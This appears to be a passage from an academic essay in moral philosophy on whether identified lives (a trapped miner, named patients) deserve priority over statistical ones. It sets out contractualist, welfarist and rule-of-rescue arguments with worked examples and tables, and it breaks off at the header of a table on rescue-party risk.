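Barry's objection depends on a sharp distinction between choosing in ignorance and choosing with knowledge. A case in which the same official makes both kinds of choice, a day apart, shows the harm this distinction can do.

A laboratory has tested the 100 men at a mine and found that one has a disease that will kill him without expensive treatment. His name is in a sealed envelope. The mining authority can pay for either the treatment, which is certain to work, or ventilation that will save two of the other 99 men on average. On Monday, with the envelope still sealed, the authority prefers the ventilation because two lives are more than one. It prefers the treatment after opening the envelope on Tuesday and reading the name.

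Yet the authority knew on Monday that the envelope held a name, and that any of the 100 names would change its mind. Changing its mind can also leave it worse off. Suppose the contractor keeps a deposit if the authority cancels the ventilation, and losing the deposit leaves no money for the miners' hearing protection. An authority that foresees this could pay the laboratory the same sum to destroy the envelope, so that it is never tempted to cancel.

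| Plan | Who gets life-saving help | Hearing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the treatment on Monday | The man in the envelope | Yes |
| Order ventilation on Monday, read the name, switch | The man in the envelope | No |
| Pay to destroy the envelope and install ventilation | About two of the other 99 | No |
| Read the name and install ventilation anyway | About two of the other 99 | Yes |

Switching is worse than paying for the treatment at once, and destroying the envelope is worse than reading it and keeping to the plan, because in each case some miners lose their hearing protection and nobody gains. Kowalczyk finds the same two failures in people who would use the lever only while the suitcases stay closed. They leave someone worse off, either by abandoning a plan or by avoiding relevant information.

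The authority could resolve to keep to Monday's plan whatever name it reads. That avoids both losses, but then the name has no influence on the decision. If the authority would still favour a man whose name it had known from the start, then two authorities with the same money and the same sick man would have to treat him differently because one of them learned his name a day later. Kowalczyk finds this sensitivity to history hard to believe.

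The envelope case is a strong objection to favouring people because one knows who they are. It is much weaker against someone who cares about concentrated risk. That person can say that the sick man was already in mortal danger on Monday, and can choose the treatment on both days. But they must then explain why they describe him as "the man in the envelope", who will certainly die without treatment, rather than by name, as someone who appeared on Monday to have only a 1-in-100 chance of being ill.

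Anna Mahtani explores this problem in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*. A doctor has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. She also knows them as Ms Smith, who has arrived first, and Ms Jones, who will come later, but she has no idea which of them is Alice. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of well-being, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. If the doctor gives the first arrival the full dose, Alice and Belinda can each expect 5 units, which is better for both than splitting it. But Ms Smith gets 10 units and Ms Jones gets 0, so splitting is better for Ms Jones, even though Ms Smith and Ms Jones are the same two people as Alice and Belinda.

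This causes trouble for any principle that relies on what is in everyone's interest beforehand, including Hare's and the one behind the miners' vote. One of the 10,001 voters is "the man who will be trapped", and under that description he would do better with the drill. Mahtani's most promising repair is to require that a policy be better for everyone under every suitable set of descriptions, and choosing the equipment would not meet that requirement. However, the total of people's prospects is the same under either set of descriptions, and only its distribution changes. Someone who adds up expected lives therefore need not choose between the two sets.

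Stefánsson thinks that raising someone's chance of survival usually matters more when that chance is low, and he tries to avoid the envelope problem by using objective chances instead of anyone's knowledge. He imagines two vaccines, each of which will kill one child. One is sure to kill a particular child with a rare mutation, and the other will kill a child at random. Stefánsson would pay extra for the random vaccine because it gives every child a good chance of survival. If an oracle then offered to name the victim, he would have no general reason to pay to remain ignorant, since the chances were real whatever anyone learned later. But he would still pay more for the random vaccine if the oracle had named its victim beforehand, even though the choice would then be between two children whose names everyone knew. He accepts that many people will find this counterintuitive.

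### Equity without identification

A view can give identified and statistical lives equal weight and still take account of who is badly off. Matthew Adler, an American legal scholar, develops a view that separates these two concerns. His *Well-Being and Equity* sets out welfarism, which ranks choices by their outcomes and outcomes by how well each person's life goes. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Matthew D. Adler*, describes Adler's rule for large public policies. It transforms each person's well-being so that gains to worse-off people count for more, adds up the results, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total.

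Suppose a miner's whole life will contain 49 units of well-being if he dies now and 81 if he survives. The square root is a simple transformation with the right shape, and on that scale saving him adds √81 − √49 = 2, whether or not anyone knew beforehand that he was the one in danger. The rescue is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the equipment 3 × 2 = 6, the same ratio as before.

Suppose the trapped man has had a much harder life, with 4 units if he dies and 36 if he survives. He gains the same 32 units as any other miner, but they count for 6 − 2 = 4, and the rescue is worth 3.6. Because of equity, his life has twice the weight it had before, but the rescue is still worth less than the equipment. If many of the 10,000 miners had lived equally hard lives, the value of the equipment would rise in the same way.

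A rival theory applies the extra weight to people's expected well-being, so the trapped man counts as badly off because he will probably die. Stefánsson explains the main difficulty with this theory through an example in which a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob does better. Under one policy the winner gets 60 units and the loser 39, and under the other they get 70 and 30. The second policy gives each of them an expected 50 units, compared with 49.5 under the first, so the rival theory ranks it higher. But whichever way the coin lands, someone who gives priority to the worse off will wish they had chosen the first, more equal policy. As with the envelope, the theory recommends a choice that its supporters know they would reject if they had more information. Adler (2015) addresses the issue in *Welfarism, Equity, and the Choice Between Statistical and Identified Victims*, and Stefánsson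 lists him with Brock, Nir Eyal and Michael Otsuka as philosophers who would look only at the expected number of lives saved.

### Uncertain benefits and small risks

An official might accept all this and still prefer the rescue because its benefit seems more certain. In the original example, though, the equipment is slightly more likely than the drill to save someone if the miners' risks are independent. If the equipment instead removed a 3% chance of an explosion that would kill 100 people, it would still save three lives on average, but 97% of the time it would save no one.

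Some people would choose the rescue on those terms, and that kind of caution can be rational. But it doesn't depend on whether the miners are identified. An official who is cautious in this way should prefer reliable ventilation for unknown miners to an attempt to reach a group of named miners that is unlikely to succeed. Caution also matters less to a government that makes many such decisions. If it faced this choice at 100 mines with independent risks, buying the equipment for every mine would have a 95% chance of preventing at least one explosion and would save 300 lives on average, while the rescues would save about 90.

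Doubt about the forecast is a better reason to hesitate. The equipment's advantage depends on an estimate that it cuts each miner's risk by 3 in 10,000. If the true figure were below 0.9 in 10,000, the rescue would save more lives. An official who has seen many safety programmes fall short might reasonably discount that estimate, but should be just as suspicious of the drilling engineers' estimate.

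Critics also object to adding up the small risks, because multiplying one miner's tiny gain by 10,000 seems to assume that many weak claims can outweigh a strong one. The usual reply is that the multiplication only predicts how many people will die. A million headaches include no deaths, but without the equipment about three more men will probably die.

This reply works only if one judges by outcomes. Someone who thinks the authority must justify itself to each miner in terms of his prospects at the time will not accept that three future deaths settle the matter, and the premise about preventing more deaths gives that person no reason to reconsider. The consistency arguments are important because they give reasons to judge by outcomes instead of assuming that one should.

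Counting expected lives also leads to awkward conclusions. Stefánsson compares saving one person from otherwise certain death with giving each of a million people, who would otherwise all die, a one-in-a-million chance of survival. Each option saves one life on average, so someone who counts only expected lives must be indifferent between them. But if the chances are independent, the second option has only a 63% chance of saving anybody, balanced by about a 26% chance of saving two or more. Many people would find it hard to be indifferent here. Identification cannot explain their reluctance, because everyone in both cases is known to face certain death without help.

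### Whom would prevention have saved?

Being able to see whom a rescue saved does not seem to make it worth more. Suppose each gas alarm recorded the name of the miner who left the tunnel in time. At the end of the year, the authority could print a list of the people it had saved. The list might help it defend its budget, but the same miners would have survived if no one had recorded their names.

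Such a list may not exist even in principle. Suppose the equipment would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 10,000 miners from 10 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000. If the authority pays for the rescue instead, about ten of the miners will die that year, but there may be no fact about which of them the equipment would have saved. Installing it would have changed shifts and working routines, and slightly different timing could have put different men under a falling rock.

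Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts from the idea that wrongs often have a particular victim. Someone who ignores your distress call wrongs you. The trapped man can complain that he was wronged, but it is unclear who could make that complaint about the missing equipment. Hare says the paper is about whether people who don't give to charity can take consolation in the thought that no person is worse off as a result. Stefánsson counts Hare among the philosophers who see some moral reason to favour identified people, but notes that Hare does not defend favouring them when more people would die as a result.

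The difficulty extends to harm and benefit in general. On a common account, an event benefits someone to the extent that they would have been worse off without it. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski, 2022) describes a puzzle for this account when there is no fact about what would have happened. If the equipment benefits only those whom it definitely saves, it may benefit nobody, even though it reliably reduces the number of deaths.

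One reply is that each of the ten men who died lost something definite, a 30% chance of surviving, and ten such losses add up to three lives. Another reply is that the number of deaths can matter even if the authority has wronged no particular person. The case for the second reply is clearest when someone does harm instead of failing to help. If a mine owner sold off working safety equipment and three more miners died each year as a result, there might be no fact about which three would otherwise have lived, but few people would accept that as a defence.

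## Whether concentrated risk gives a person a stronger claim

The trapped man can agree that his name is irrelevant and still object that he has far more at stake than anyone else in the mine. Contractualism, a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, gives that kind of objection great weight. It holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people can reject a principle only because of what it would do to a particular person. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Utilitarians, who add up benefits, would let Ann die if there were enough headaches. Contractualists would save her, because they compare her complaint with each of the others separately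 and hers is always stronger.

They refuse to add complaints together because nobody experiences the total. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's point that if two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, no one there is in twice as much pain. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) repeats Scanlon's example of a worker who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for about 15 minutes and upset millions of viewers, but Scanlon thinks the station should free him anyway. Scanlon uses numbers only to break ties, when the strongest complaints on each side are equal. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) quotes his later remark that this part of his book seemed to him the "least satisfactory".

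In both examples, everyone knows who will suffer and how much. The mining authority knows only the odds, so a contractualist has to decide how much weight to give a complaint about a risk.

### Two verdicts on the mine

Ex ante contractualists measure a complaint by how much a choice changes a person's prospects. The trapped man stands to gain 0.9 and each other miner only 0.0003, so on this view the authority should drill. Adding more miners makes no difference. If ten million people each gained 0.0003 from the equipment, the equipment would save 3,000 lives on average, but the trapped man would still have the strongest complaint.

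Ex post contractualists look at how people fare in the end. On their view, the three or so miners who would probably die without the equipment each have as strong a complaint as the trapped man, so the authority should buy the equipment because that would probably save more people. Scanlon originally took this view and said to set aside how likely anyone was to bear a burden.

Ignoring likelihood would be odd, since the equipment might save nobody. Steuwer describes a more careful ex post method, though he does not endorse it. It assigns a complaint to "the worst-off miner", whoever he turns out to be, and reduces it by the chance that no one dies. The second worst-off miner's complaint depends on the chance of at least two deaths, and so on. If the equipment would remove the miners' whole risk, and their risks are independent, the first three miners' complaints are worth 0.95, 0.80 and 0.58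 of a life. The trapped man's is worth 0.9, so the method narrowly favors the equipment even if only the strongest complaint on each side counts. If the drill were certain to work, his complaint would be worth 1, and the verdict would depend on whether 1 and 0.95 are close enough to count as a tie.

### Three vaccines

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is the best-known defence of the ex ante view. In Rüger's version of its main example, a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines.

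| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 |
| Unreliable | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others | 1,000 |
| Gene-dependent | Fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 whose genotype doctors already know | 1,000 |

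Frick prefers the unreliable vaccine to the paralysing one, but the paralysing vaccine to the gene-dependent one. He argues by asking what someone who cared about only one child would choose. For a child called Ann, Rüger values a life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. The paralysing vaccine is then worth 8 to her and the unreliable one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The calculation is the same for every other child, so a government that chooses the unreliable vaccine can tell each family, whatever happens, that it chose what was best for their child on the evidence it had. If it chose the gene-dependent vaccine, it could not say this to the families of the 1,000 children for whom it knew the vaccine would fail.

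An ex post contractualist would choose the paralysing vaccine over either alternative, because otherwise at least one child will almost certainly die. That seems far too cautious. Żuradzki (2018) points out in *The normative significance of identifiability* that people accept vaccines against serious but non-fatal childhood diseases even though the vaccines carry a remote risk of death. Scanlon later changed his position and, according to Rüger, credited an early version of Frick's paper.

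The one-child argument can also justify a very large number of deaths. On Rüger's figures, the unreliable vaccine would be better for each child even if it failed 19% of the time and 190,000 of the million children died. Someone who rejects that conclusion may think that a paralysed leg reduces a life's value by much less than a fifth, or may doubt that a government should treat the children as a million separate gambles.

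The unreliable vaccine is in every child's interest beforehand. The same reasoning supports the miners' unanimous vote for the equipment before anyone knows who will be trapped, but it does not show what to do once one man's interests conflict with everyone else's.

### Trapped miners and HIV patients

In Frick's own mining example, one trapped man will die without a costly rescue, but the same money could instead pay for safety measures that cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Those measures would save two lives on average. In Rüger's reconstruction, the argument for the rescue starts with two people. If one could either save Ann from certain death or cut Bob's risk from 3% to 1%, one should clearly save Ann. Each of the 100 miners has the same claim as Bob, and contractualists may not add those claims together, so the trapped man's claim is the strongest.

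Rüger thinks this applies the ban on adding too broadly, because many small accident risks, unlike many headaches, can result in a death. He also doubts that ex post contractualists must abandon the trapped man, because there is only about a 60% chance that the safety measures would save two or more people. The method Steuwer describes gives the worst-off of the 100 a complaint worth only 0.87, compared with 1 for the trapped man. Both views may therefore support the rescue, which makes the example a poor test between them.

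Frick accepts that his view "goes too far" when enough lives are at stake. With 1,000 other miners, the safety measures would save 20 lives on average, and somewhere around that number he would let the trapped man die. His reason is the much greater loss of life, which is not a contractualist reason. So the strongest individual claim is one consideration among several, and nobody has said how many expected lives it is worth. In the $10 million choice, it would have to be worth at least three and a third expected lives.

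Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could defend their own theory in the same way, by choosing the unreliable vaccine because a million paralysed legs are too great a loss. If both theories need utilitarian reasoning in their hard cases, it is less clear what either adds.

In a chapter of Cohen and colleagues' book, Frick applied the argument to HIV. As Żuradzki recounts, the bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler had argued in 2009 that prevention in Africa would save more lives than treatment for the same money, and that statistical lives are "just as real" as identified ones. Frick replied that people who are already sick have a special claim partly because they are identified. Suppose a budget could either treat 1,000 patients who would otherwise die, or cut the risk of fatal infection from 3% to 1% for 100,000 other people. Prevention would save 2,000 lives on average, but each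 patient has 50 times as much at stake as anyone it would protect. (Real programmes overlap more than this, since effective treatment also makes patients much less likely to pass on the virus.)

### The Californian nobody can name

The sharpest disagreement is over whose chance of harm should reduce the weight of a complaint. In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka argues that one should discount a harm by the chance that *someone* will suffer it, rather than by the chance that any particular person will.

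His argument uses a series of examples, which Steuwer retells. A comet is carrying a pathogen that will kill millions of Americans, and the government can stop it in two ways. With the first, Bob Johnson of Boca Raton, Florida, would lose a leg. The second would release a dust cloud over California that is certain to kill exactly one of the state's 40 million people, someone with a rare genetic predisposition. Each Californian has only a 1-in-40-million chance of being that person, a risk no greater than many people take when they cross a road. If their complaints are discounted to match that risk, saving Bob's leg takes priority over saving a life. But the dust is certain to kill a real person in California, and not knowing who it is seems a bad reason to discount that person's complaint almost to nothing.

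In the next example, a giant roulette wheel spins above California and drops a ball on one person at random. Before the spin, there is no fact about who will die. Otsuka would still let Bob lose his leg, because someone is certain to die otherwise. Steuwer disagrees and thinks the government may spare Bob's leg and spin the wheel. In his view, the person with the gene can object to a 100% risk of death because that person's fate is already settled, but nobody is in that position before the wheel spins.

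That makes the verdict depend heavily on timing. If the wheel spun a minute before the government had to decide, and the result stayed secret, there would be a particular doomed Californian and the verdict would reverse. It is hard to see why that minute should matter so much. Steuwer can reply that the spin changes something real, while learning a name changes only what the government knows. This is a better distinction than one based on names, but it still allows the government to accept a certain death in order to save someone's leg.

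A third version shows why the discount has to be gradual. Each of California's 40 million people has a gun pointed at them, and each gun independently has a 1-in-40-million chance of firing. The chance that at least one person dies is 63%, and the chance that at least two die is 26%. Some contractualists would count a future victim's complaint only if a death is guaranteed, so they would not count it here. But that rule would also permit spinning the roulette wheel if there were even a tiny chance that the ball would miss everyone. Otsuka would instead prevent the greatest expected harm when neither the number of victims nor their identities are known, and in the mine case that means buying the equipment.

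### Tests and officials who prefer not to know

Rüger raises a similar objection using the vaccine example. Suppose doctors have tested all the children and found 1,000 for whom the gene-dependent vaccine will fail, but their computer system breaks down before anyone learns which children they are. On the available evidence, each child now has a 0.1% chance of dying, as with the unreliable vaccine. An ex ante contractualist who rejects the gene-dependent vaccine when the children are known must accept it here, then reject it if a technician recovers the files, even though neither the vaccine nor the children have changed.

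| Choice | Frick: each person's chance on the evidence | Otsuka: the chance that someone is harmed | Steuwer: each person's chance on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's leg or the Californian with the gene | Spare Bob's leg | Spare the Californian | Spare the Californian |
| Bob's leg or the roulette wheel | Spare Bob's leg | Spare the Californians | Sparing Bob's leg is permissible |
| Paralysing vaccine or unreliable vaccine, if failures are truly random | Unreliable | Paralysing | Unreliable |
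| Paralysing vaccine or gene-dependent vaccine, with the names lost | Gene-dependent | Paralysing | Paralysing |

Hiding a victim's identity can even reverse a contractualist's verdict on whether to save them. In another of Rüger's examples, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and will kill them all unless someone chooses where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the hostage inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, which have thicker glass, the splinters will slightly but permanently disfigure the people inside, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. When everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Shooting at it then gives each of them an expected well-being of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for the alternative, so ex ante contractualists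 must let the person inside die.

This is close to the trade they refused to make between Ann's life and other people's headaches. Frick calls the method "counting the numbers without aggregating" because each hostage, considered separately, has better prospects. But a theory that protects Zeta only while people can see her protects the person in greatest danger rather unreliably.

It also gives officials the same reason not to run a test that the mining authority had to destroy the sealed envelope. Frick answers that when testing is extremely expensive, the government can tell each child that there are reasonable limits on what it should spend to learn more about their case. He would expect the government to use a test that is simple and free. Żuradzki objects that most tests fall between these extremes. A permissible vaccine could become wrongful because a new laboratory method made the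 test cheaper, or because a new minister was more curious than the last.

A change in the price of a test can be a good reason to change a policy. If the government could produce both vaccines, a test would let it give the gene-dependent vaccine to 999,000 children and the paralysing one to the other 1,000. At $10 a child, testing would prevent 1,000 deaths for $10 million, or $10,000 each. Not knowing who those children were would be a poor excuse for an official who had refused to test. This reason to look for vulnerable people applies even if their lives count for no more than anyone else's, because information often makes better options available.

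### Small risks taken many times

A risk that looks negligible in one decision can kill many people if officials keep making the same choice. Suppose the government of a country of a million people faces the same decision 1,000 times. Each time, one known resident will lose a leg unless the government exposes everyone to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. If officials judge each occasion separately, they will always save the leg, because a one-in-a-million risk gives each person only a very weak complaint. After all 1,000 decisions, the government will have saved 1,000 legs and killed about 1,000 people.

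If every resident was equally likely to be the one whose leg was in danger, each has exchanged a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a leg for roughly the same chance of dying, which almost nobody would want. Satisfying the strongest ex ante complaint in each choice has produced a policy that is worse for everyone ex ante.

The mine has the same problem on a smaller scale. If one miner is trapped and the equipment needs replacing every year for 40 years, always drilling saves 36 lives on average, while always buying equipment saves 120. Under Frick's rule for HIV, the people infected this year because the budget went to treatment become next year's patients, each with as strong a claim as this year's patients. Eventually there may be too little money to treat them all.

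An ex ante contractualist could answer that we should judge the whole policy instead of each decision. That gives the right result for the series of 1,000 choices, but it also removes much of the reason to drill, since miners who all run similar risks would vote for the equipment. Frick cannot easily give this answer. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, notes that Frick's method depends on how risks are distributed at the moment of choice, regardless of how they were distributed earlier.

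Repetition does not weaken every claim based on concentrated risk, however. Suppose 100 of a mine's 10,000 men always work under a bad roof that gives each of them a 1% risk of death every year. Propping up the roof would save about one life a year. Better ventilation would cut the annual risk by 2 in 10,000 for each of the other 9,900 and save about two. Over 40 years, each man under the roof has a 33% chance of being killed by it, while poor ventilation adds less than one percentage point to each of the other men's risk of death. Because the roof risk always falls on the same men, they can reasonably object to a policy that always chooses the option that saves more lives.

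The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose found a similar conflict in public health, where helping the people at highest risk may save fewer lives than slightly reducing everyone's risk. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) argues that ex ante contractualism fits many people's intuitions about such cases but probably cannot fit all of them. John also argues that it identifies important considerations but is not a complete ethics of risk. The roof workers' case seems to be the best example of what the theory gets right.

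### Is concentration the right thing to measure?

Nir Eyal, one of the editors of Cohen and colleagues' book, doubts that concentrated risk matters morally, and Zameska cites his chapter, *Concentrated Risk, the Coventry Blitz, Chamberlain's Cancer*, as an example of this view. One reason for doubt is Hare's argument that people who die are not significantly better off for having had a good chance of living. Another is that nearly everyone killed in an accident faces concentrated risk before dying. Each miner who dies for lack of better equipment will also face almost certain death at some point, perhaps for half a second under a falling rock. The trapped man differs from him mainly in that his danger lasts long enough for a drilling team to arrive.

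That difference matters a lot in practice, because a rescuer can help only one of them at that stage. It is less obvious why the difference should make one life worth more than the other when the authority could save either by acting now.

Norman Daniels defends the opposite view. Żuradzki quotes his claim that "the concentration of risk matters morally" and illustrates it with five women. Without help, Alice will certainly die, and so will one of her four friends. Nobody knows which friend, so each has a 75% chance of surviving. A rescuer can save either Alice or the friend in danger, but not both. Daniels would favour Alice, and more strongly if the other victim would be one of 100 women instead of one of four.

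In this example one person dies whatever happens, so letting Alice's greater risk break the tie does not raise the expected number of deaths, whereas choosing the drill over the equipment raises it by about two. Someone could easily accept the first choice and reject the second.

Żuradzki also gives a counterexample in which all five people will die without help. We can either save Anthony for certain or save one of the other four at random. Everyone starts with the same risk, so concentrated risk is no reason to prefer Anthony, and fairness in spreading chances seems to favour the four. But Anthony has the strongest claim on Frick's measure, because he would gain a whole life and each of the others only a quarter of one. Daniels is concerned with how likely people are to die without help, and Frick with how much help would improve their chances. These ideas are easy to confuse in the case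 of the trapped miner, who is likely to die without help and whose chances would improve the most with it.

Zameska offers a different reason to favour him, based on the certainty that he exists. If someone had to choose between firing a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person and destroying a box with a one-in-six chance of containing a person, the risk of killing someone would be the same. Zameska thinks a contractualist should destroy the box, because one certainly owes a justification to the person facing the gun, while there may be nobody in the box to owe one to. The same reasoning favours destroying the box even if it might contain 100 people. Zameska accepts this result and adds that some readers may treat it as an objection to contractualism.

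This argument does little to favor rescuing the trapped man over providing the equipment. The other 10,000 miners already exist, and each can ask for a justification today. There is a 95% chance that at least one of them will die for lack of the equipment. Zameska tentatively suggests discounting a complaint by the chance that no one is in a position to make it, which here would reduce its weight by only 5%.

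### Reasonable disagreement and fair process

In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels considers what a government should do when thoughtful people cannot agree about this. He had already worked on a similar problem, how to ration health care, with the psychiatrist James Sabin. Their proposal, accountability for reasonableness, requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, rely on considerations that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and hear appeals. It also requires some way to ensure that they do so.

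A mining authority could do the same by announcing, before any collapse, how many expected lives it would give up for a rescue. It might say it would drill if the money could save no more than two lives elsewhere. Men who worked under the bad roof could argue for a higher limit, and others could ask why a trapped man's life should get any extra weight. When a collapse came, the authority would have a rule to apply, and the trapped man's family would know where the rule came from.

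The timing of the discussion matters. A vote after the collapse would go 10,000 to one, and contractualists would say that counting those votes just adds up weak complaints. A vote beforehand is fairer to the man who will be trapped, but the miners would probably choose the equipment unless they care about more than their own chances. So even the choice of procedure partly depends on the question the procedure is supposed to settle. A fair process can give people a good reason to accept a decision they think is wrong, but it cannot establish whether two is the right number.

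### What a sound argument would justify

If the argument for concentrated risk succeeds, people get extra weight because of the size of their risk or how far help would reduce it. As Rüger points out, Frick's argument supports an identified person only when that person has a stronger claim than anyone else. The man behind the rockfall gets the full extra weight even though nobody knows his name, and a miner whose photograph is in the newspaper gets none if his risk is the same as everyone else's. Likewise, if two men are trapped in separate tunnels with the same chance of rescue, a letter from one man's daughter does not strengthen his claim.

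The argument also does not justify most of the preferences that psychologists have looked for in donors. In the Habitat for Humanity experiment, judging by what donors knew, each family's prospects were the same in both versions of the letter. The appeal for Rokia gave donors no reason to think she was in greater danger than a hungry child in Malawi.

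## Whether there is a special duty to rescue people in visible danger

Most people who wanted to drill for the trapped man would argue that nobody can leave a man to die while there is a way to reach him, rather than argue from the size of his risk. In 1986 the American medical ethicist Albert Jonsen named this conviction the rule of rescue, the felt duty to save identifiable people from imminent death with little regard to cost. Jonsen, who had helped to assess new medical technologies, noticed that people who readily judged life-improving treatments by their cost-effectiveness could not bring themselves to refuse life-saving ones. Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, quotes his examples of throwing a rope to the drowning and sending teams to search for the snowbound. Jonsen thought the imperative had great moral significance, but he also thought it "seems to grow into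 a compulsion, more instinctive than rational."

The compulsion soon proved strong in Oregon, where, after a 1989 law, officials ranked by cost-effectiveness the treatments that the state's public insurance for poor people might cover. The ranking put treatments such as tooth capping above life-saving operations such as appendectomies, and officials had to reorder much of the list because they and the public wanted the life-saving operations to come first. The physician David Hadorn concluded that people "cannot stand idly by when an identified person's life is visibly threatened". But this psychological claim doesn't establish a duty to rescue, since people might be unable to stand by even when they should.

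### Taking the rule apart

The rule combines four conditions: the victim is identifiable, death is close, death is nearly certain without help, and the rescuer gives little weight to cost. A case can meet some of these conditions and not others. Suppose 100 people reach hospital tonight after heart attacks, and a drug given to all of them will save one who would otherwise have died by morning. The danger is as urgent as a drowning, but no doctor will ever know whose life the drug saved. A man of 30 with an inherited disease that will kill him at about 50 unless he starts treatment within the next few years is identified, and his death is nearly certain without help, but it is not close. A sailor adrift with a 10% chance of dying before a ship passes is identified and in danger now, and a coastguard would go out for him even though he will probably survive.

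It is not obvious what makes a danger imminent. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* (März, Holm and Schlander, 2021) describes the philosopher Weyma Lübbe's view that urgency depends on the last moment at which help can still work. For example, a surgeon should remove a malignant melanoma before it spreads, even if the patient feels well and would live for some time without the operation. März and colleagues apply this view to people over 85, among whom more than a quarter of Covid-19 infections were fatal. The last good chance to rescue them came before they caught the virus, so protective equipment and vaccines could count as rescue.

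This makes the line between rescue and prevention much less clear. The last chance to save a miner from next month's explosion may come on the day the authority turns down the safety equipment. Lübbe does not draw this conclusion, since she writes about the probable death of an identified person, but the urgency is the same whether or not anyone knows who the miner is.

The rule of rescue differs from the duty of easy rescue because it disregards cost. The duty of easy rescue, which few people dispute, requires people to prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. A public body cannot follow the rule of rescue literally, because one rescue could use up its whole budget. Charlton uses a weaker version, in which the rescuer need only accept a significant loss elsewhere. The practical question is then whether a public body should pay more to save someone in visible danger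 than to save a life in some other way.

### Compassion and symbolism

Slote defends the duty by appeal to character, holding that an act is wrong if it shows less empathy than a fully caring person would have. Someone who ordered ventilation equipment while men were suffocating underground would seem to lack that empathy. Because empathy is strongest towards what is present, his view favours helping the trapped miner, but also the 100 heart patients, at least for anyone standing on the ward. It gives less support to helping the man with the inherited disease, although he is the one whom doctors can identify.

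One can accept this account of character and still reject the rescue. It would be alarming if an official felt nothing for the trapped man, but an official might care deeply about him and still buy the equipment, just as a nurse in a disaster may grieve for a patient she had to pass over. Tony Hope, a medical ethicist at Oxford, directs the charge of callousness at people who prefer the rescue. He argues that they are not moved enough by the larger number who will die and be mourned, because they cannot yet picture those people.

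Slote can answer Stefánsson's worry about people who get no empathy by saying that a fully caring person would not leave anyone out. But if he corrects ordinary empathy there, he needs a reason not to also correct people's weaker empathy for victims they cannot yet see.

A second defence concerns what a rescue expresses. By spending up to $20 million to rescue 33 men, Chile declared that it would not put a price on their lives, and perhaps that declaration has value of its own. The American legal philosopher Charles Fried rejected this kind of argument in his 1969 article *The Value of Life*. He thought it odd to symbolise concern for human life by doing less than one could to save it. A rescue that results in three deaths elsewhere appears to honour the value of life only to people who do not know about those deaths.

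Fried's objection is weaker if the message is for the victim. A trapped man who hears the drill stop knows that other people have decided to leave him. No miner has that experience when the authority turns down a ventilation contract. Being abandoned is an additional harm, and avoiding it could justify some extra spending. However, this harm has little to do with whether the rescuers know who he is, and an unconscious man would not suffer it. It also seems too small to outweigh two additional deaths. If the message is for the public instead, the argument implies that a televised rescue should take priority over an identical one that is not televised.

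### Solidarity and reassurance

The philosopher Marcel Verweij, in a chapter of Cohen and colleagues' book, doubts that the claims of individuals can support the rule and appeals to group solidarity instead. Members of a crew or a village stand by each other when one of them is in trouble, and a group that stopped doing so would lose something its members value. Miners, for example, often take considerable risks to dig for a colleague. People act in solidarity against a threat they can see and fight together, so urgency matters more than whether the victim is identified. Solidarity is also limited to the group, so it gives a government little reason to favour a trapped foreigner over its own residents.

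However, the three or so miners who would die without the equipment belong to the same group. Solidarity is a much more persuasive reason for a rescue when rescuers give their own effort and money, as the private donors to the San José rescue did, than when the money would otherwise have protected the trapped miners' workmates.

McKie and Richardson (2003), in *The rule of rescue*, give a defence that utilitarians could accept: people benefit from believing that they live in a caring society, and rescues strengthen that belief. In the $10 million choice, drilling saves 2.1 fewer lives on average than the equipment. If each statistical life is valued at $10 million, the reassurance would have to be worth $21 million to make up for this. That is $2,100 each if only the 10,000 other miners feel reassured, or about $1 each if everyone in a country of 20 million does.

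So a rare and famous rescue might well be worth its cost, but the same argument fails for routine decisions. If officials made 1,000 such choices a year, each resident would have to value the reassurance at more than $1,000 a year, and would never hear about most of the rescues. The policy might also be less reassuring to people who looked at it closely. A miner could feel less safe on learning that the authority would pay $11 million per life to dig men out but refused to pay $3.3 million per life to protect them.

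McKie and Richardson also see a problem of fairness, because people should not be treated differently on morally irrelevant grounds, and being identifiable seems to be one of them. By their argument, the most help would go to people whose rescue reassures the most onlookers, so a patient with more publicity would get more help than an equally sick patient with less.

### Who pays for a rescue

When a budget is fixed, money spent on rescuing one person can't be spent on others. Hope compares a preventive drug that costs £20,000 for each year of life it saves with a treatment for dying patients that costs £50,000 per year. For £1 million, the drug gives people 50 extra years of life and the treatment gives them 20. He points out that people who would happily give up a restaurant meal to rescue a stranded sailor are imagining that they would lose only a luxury, whereas paying for a rescue from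 a fixed health budget may mean that another patient dies.

Hope also tests the idea that everyone else should accept a tiny risk to save someone in mortal danger. A trapped miner needs a rescue party, and the more people join it, the safer each of them is.

| Size of the rescue party | Each rescuer's risk of death | Expected deaths among rescuers |
|---|---|---|
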